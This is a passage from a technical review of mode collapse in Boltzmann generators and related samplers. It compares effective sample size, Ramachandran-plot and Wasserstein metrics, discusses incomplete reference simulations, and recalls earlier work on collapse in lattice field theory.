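Because ΔG depends on a ratio of weights, a small missing mass can cause a large physical error. Suppose a state has 1% of the weight and a sampler gives it 0.1%. The missing mass is only 0.009, but the state's free energy is wrong by 2.3 k_BT, or about 5.8 kJ/mol at 300 kelvin. If the sampler never enters the state, the estimated free energy is infinite.

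True samples take a lot of computation to produce. Molecular dynamics, the standard simulation method, advances in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, while crossings between states typically take between a microsecond and a second, according to *Looking Under the Streetlight* (Olsson, Noé and colleagues, 2026), so one crossing can take a billion steps or far more. Xu's test on a cluster of 13 atoms showed that searching γ for the modes is not a dependable substitute.

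### Boltzmann generators

Frank Noé and colleagues introduced Boltzmann generators in 2019. A Boltzmann generator is a sampler, usually a normalizing flow, with a computable density q(x). It approximates the distribution of a molecule's arrangements, then corrects its draws with importance weights. Some Boltzmann generators learn from the energy function alone, while others learn from molecular dynamics data and can also inherit its gaps.

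Olsson and colleagues distinguish these from Boltzmann emulators, which produce samples without a density. An emulator's samples therefore cannot be reweighted, nor can their effective sample size be computed, so evaluation depends entirely on reference data.

### Missing regions in plots of backbone angles

The shape of a peptide's backbone depends mainly on pairs of rotation angles, φ and ψ. A Ramachandran plot is a two-dimensional histogram of one such pair, and a state the sampler has lost often shows up as an empty region.

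Von Klitzing and colleagues used these plots to evaluate their flows on four peptides. Their method, constrained mass transport, moves the flow from a broad distribution to the target in stages. It limits the KL divergence between successive stages and how fast the entropy falls. The table compares it with reverse-KL training and with forward-KL training on molecular dynamics samples. The error is the total variation distance between the flow's Ramachandran plots and those from molecular dynamics, averaged over the angle pairs.

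| Peptide (dimensions) | Reverse KL: ESS | Reverse KL: error | Constrained: ESS | Constrained: error | Forward KL: ESS | Forward KL: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine dipeptide (60) | 94% | 0.014 | 98% | 0.009 | 82% | 0.011 |
| Alanine tetrapeptide (120) | 75% | 0.029 | 69% | 0.014 | 45% | 0.015 |
| Alanine hexapeptide (180) | 22% | 0.077 | 30% | 0.025 | 11% | 0.019 |
| ELIL tetrapeptide (219) | 1.3% | 0.261 | 26% | 0.031 | 5.9% | 0.016 |

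On the hexapeptide, the reverse-KL flow has twice the ESS of the flow trained on true samples but four times its error. On ELIL, a peptide with bulkier side chains, the reverse-KL flow misplaces about a quarter of the probability in an average plot. Its ESS there is very low, so a collapsed sampler does not always have a good ESS.

Total variation can understate the loss of a rare state. On alanine dipeptide, the reverse-KL flow's total variation error is only about 1.4 times that of constrained mass transport. But the forward KL divergence between the plots, which heavily penalises regions the sampler leaves empty, is 0.0166 for the flow and 0.0015 for constrained mass transport. Importance weighting lowers the flow's divergence only to 0.0157, as one would expect if the flow almost never visits part of the plot.

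The paper's results include an exception to its claim that constrained mass transport is best on every system and metric. On ELIL, an older method that lowers the temperature in stages has a smaller Ramachandran error, 0.025 against 0.031, although its ESS is about half as large and only two of its four runs succeeded. A figure caption also contradicts the main text about the hexapeptide. The main text says that the entropy limit alone avoids visible collapse, but the caption says that both limits are necessary.

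Ramachandran plots can also hide missing modes, because each covers only one pair of angles. Suppose two parts of a peptide can each be in state a or b, and all four combinations are equally likely. A sampler that produces only aa and bb, equally often, reproduces every plot exactly but misses half the target distribution.

Diffusion samplers have had more trouble with molecules. Choi and colleagues trained several on alanine dipeptide, and three, including the path integral sampler, failed with numerical errors. The two best versions both combined SMC with an importance-weighted replay buffer, and one also used short MCMC runs. Adding MCMC raised the ELBO from −180.3 to −179.5, which is within the variation between runs, but worsened the EUBO from −166 to −156. Choosing by ELBO would therefore slightly favour the version whose EUBO is ten nats worse. The gaps between the bounds are 14 and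 24 nats, too wide to put any limit on the missing mass.

The same experiment shows that the definition of a lost mode can depend on the purpose. Alanine dipeptide has a mirror-image form with the same energy under ordinary force fields. Choi and colleagues raised the energy of this form so that their samplers would avoid it. A coverage score for this modified target should not count the mirror image as a lost mode.

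### Distances on energies, torsions and slow coordinates

*Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (Rehman, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sampler that generates a molecule one coordinate at a time, much as a language model generates text. The paper evaluates the sampler with three 2-Wasserstein distances between generated and reference samples, each computed on a simplified description of the molecule.

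The energy distance compares only the distributions of U. Small errors in bond lengths change the energy sharply, so the distance is a sensitive test of local accuracy, but it can miss collapse completely. In the forty-mode example, the energy is −log γ. Every mode has the same shape, so samplers A and B reproduce the target's energy distribution exactly and score zero, while sampler C, which has lost no modes, scores about 17.6. Olsson and colleagues likewise object that energy histograms can look right when the samples are in the wrong region.

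The torsion distance compares the backbone angles and treats them as circular, so that 359° is close to 1°. Like any transport distance, it changes little when the sampler misses a low-weight state. Missing a state with 1% of the weight, two radians from its neighbours, adds about 0.04 to the squared distance, which a modest improvement in the common states can cancel.

The third distance compares samples along the two slowest coordinates from time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA), which finds the combinations of coordinates that stay correlated for longest during a simulation. Transitions between states are usually the slowest motions, so these coordinates tend to separate the states. However, fitting them requires a long simulation, and a simulation that never visited a state can't be used to identify the coordinates that lead there.

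These distances can rank samplers differently. On unseen four-residue peptides, with 200,000 energy evaluations, a version of the new sampler has a lower energy distance than the earlier flow Prose (0.531 against 0.646). But Prose has lower distances on torsions (0.607 against 0.649) and slow coordinates (0.349 against 0.379).

A sample can also score worse because it covers more of the target. Rehman and colleagues tracked ordinary molecular dynamics simulations of eight-residue peptides. After about ten million energy evaluations, the simulations began to jump to new states, and the slow-coordinate distance often rose sharply. A simulation that has just entered a second state can easily spend too much time there at first and end up further from the reference than when it had visited only one.

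### The dispute over effective sample size

Rehman and colleagues leave ESS out of their main results. They argue that it rewards samplers for dropping states and that a few numerical outliers can dominate it in high dimensions. They also point out that it loses its usual meaning when a method resamples during generation.

The clearest example is tri-alanine, a peptide of three residues. FALCON, a flow that generates samples in a few steps, has a higher ESS than the autoregressive sampler but misses a state that is visible in the reference Ramachandran plot. The torsion distance, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.452 for FALCON and 0.311 for the autoregressive sampler.

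On alanine dipeptide the torsion distance fails as well. The state with positive φ was present after 110 passes through the training data and gone after 370, although both ESS and the torsion distance improved in between. Rehman and colleagues attribute the loss to the training set, whose makers had copied samples from this rare state many times to make it more common. The model memorised the copies and gave them a very high density q(x). Their weights γ(x)/q(x) became tiny, so the importance weighting removed the state. Unlike in the usual collapse, the raw draws could still contain the state. Comparing the plots before and after weighting would show whether the model or the weighting lost it.

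Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, want every paper that can compute ESS to report it. They call it the only diagnostic for Boltzmann generators that needs no reference data. They cite a flow that modelled a rare state badly despite having a good likelihood on test data and a good Ramachandran plot. Of the three checks, only the ESS, at about 3%, indicated a problem.

Olsson and colleagues also say that a sampler can drop a state and keep a high ESS, as Xu proved, and they want a reference comparison reported alongside the ESS wherever one exists. Both papers reject a high ESS as evidence of coverage. Their disagreement is about whether a low ESS is informative enough to report.

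The case for reporting ESS seems stronger. A low ESS shows that the weights are uneven, and a reader can ask whether the cause is a neglected state, a poor shape or a numerical error. The objection about resampling applies to only one method in Rehman and colleagues' own comparison, because the others use ordinary importance weights. But ranking samplers by ESS would be a mistake, as the tri-alanine result shows.

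Anyone reporting an ESS should also state how they treated the largest weights. Rehman and colleagues follow earlier work in clipping the largest 0.2%, because numerical errors can produce huge weights, but so does a neglected state. In the two-peak example, a sampler with a 0.1% share in the right peak has an ESS of 0.01. Clipping the top 0.2% of weights to the level of the rest would raise its ESS to 1.00 and remove the only warning that the sampler neglects that peak.

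### References that lack the rare states

A distance to reference data is useful only if the data include the states in question. Olsson and colleagues list four widely used collections of molecular simulations, with roughly 10 to 100 nanoseconds per system. If a protein leaves its current state once every 10 microseconds on average, a 100-nanosecond simulation has about a 1% chance of showing it leave. Simulations this short are useful for testing small fluctuations within a state, but provide little information about the balance between states.

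An incomplete reference can make a collapsed sampler look perfect, and it also penalises a correct one. If the reference is missing a state with 30% of the weight, a correct sampler appears to put 30% of its draws where there should be none.

Olsson and colleagues describe a case from work by Viguera Diez, Schreiner and Olsson in which a model trained on simulations of about a nanosecond predicted states that were in neither the training data nor the test data. By the usual standard these were hallucinations, but much longer simulations, together with methods that speed up rare transitions, confirmed that the states were physical. The case shows that absence from a short reference simulation is weak evidence against a state, though one case cannot show how often apparent hallucinations are real. For a Boltzmann generator, the importance weights offer a further test, since a spurious state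 should have almost no weight.

Longer reference simulations can still be incomplete. For eight-residue peptides, Rehman and colleagues use test simulations 50 times as long as their longest comparison run, but they warn that even these may not have fully mixed, because the first jumps between states occur so late.

The reference must also follow the same energy function as the target. If it comes from another force field, a sampler can score worse even though it samples its own target correctly. The alanine dipeptide data above have this problem on a small scale, because the simulated structures were adjusted with a different energy model from the one used for the importance weights.

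Even a good reference doesn't help if the measure can't distinguish between states. Many papers report the root-mean-square fluctuation (RMSF), how far each atom typically moves from its average position. Olsson and colleagues computed it for a protein domain with three slowly exchanging states. The RMSF was nearly the same within each state as over all three, so a sampler confined to one state could still match the reference RMSF.

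For example, suppose two equally weighted states differ by half a standard deviation in each of 300 independent coordinates. They are well separated, at 8.7 standard deviations apart overall, but losing one of them lowers the fluctuation in each coordinate by only 3%.

Olsson and colleagues recommend reporting at least one quantity that depends on the balance between states, such as their populations or free-energy differences. For proteins with a known structure, one can call a sample folded if it has more than half of that structure's atomic contacts, compute ΔG from the fraction of folded samples, and compare it with a laboratory measurement. This avoids a long simulation, although a disagreement could come from the force field as well as the sampler. They also accept imperfect references. Their three-state simulation has not fully converged, but it can still show that a sampler has found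 only one of the three states.

### An earlier warning from lattice field theory

The same problem arises in lattice field theory, which represents a field by its values on a grid. *Detecting and mitigating mode-collapse for flow-based sampling of lattice field theories* (Nicoli, Anders and colleagues, 2023) studies a field φ whose action S, an energy-like function, stays the same when every value changes sign. The target is proportional to e^(−S), and a parameter κ controls how strongly neighbouring sites align. Above about κ = 0.275, the target splits into two equally weighted modes, one mostly positive and one mostly negative.

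Their main interest was the free energy, F = −T log Z. A collapsed sampler underestimates Z and so overestimates F, by 0.69T if it loses one of two equal modes. On a 16 by 8 lattice this is only about 0.005T per site, but the flows' statistical errors can be far smaller, so a wrong estimate can look precise.

Nicoli and colleagues proposed comparing the reverse and forward estimates of Z. When the flow misses part of the target, the reverse estimate gives an upper bound on F and the forward estimate a lower bound, apart from sampling error. They measure collapse by the ratio of the reverse estimate of Z to the forward one, which is the share of the target that the flow covers.

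On the 16-by-8 lattice, this measure was about 0.5 for a reverse-KL flow at κ between 0.4 and 0.7, and plots showed that the flow had found only one of the two modes. Building the sign symmetry into the flow fixed this. But on a 64-by-8 lattice, the symmetric flow also fitted badly, and the measure fell towards zero. Since there were only two modes, this value does not mean that the flow had lost nearly all of them. Very uneven weights also make both estimates of Z unreliable in a finite sample, so a bad fit can look like lost modes.

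The measure also bounds the error in other quantities. If an observable has absolute value at most B, losing a region changes its importance-weighted average, computed with the true Z, by at most B times the lost share. The paper's printed formula mistakenly multiplies B by the covered share, which would imply no error for a sampler that covers nothing, but its derivation gives the correct bound.

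Flows trained with the forward KL kept both modes and agreed with conventional simulation on both lattices, but they needed 50 million target samples for training. Training on target samples can make sense for free energies, because conventional methods must simulate a series of κ values to reach the one of interest. With the paper's step size and chain length, reaching κ = 0.5 takes 50 simulations of 500,000 steps each, or 25 million samples. That is half as many as the flow used, but the flow's final estimate had a much smaller statistical error.

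Collapse onto one of several symmetric states remains a problem in more recent lattice work, as the Ising results in *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* showed.
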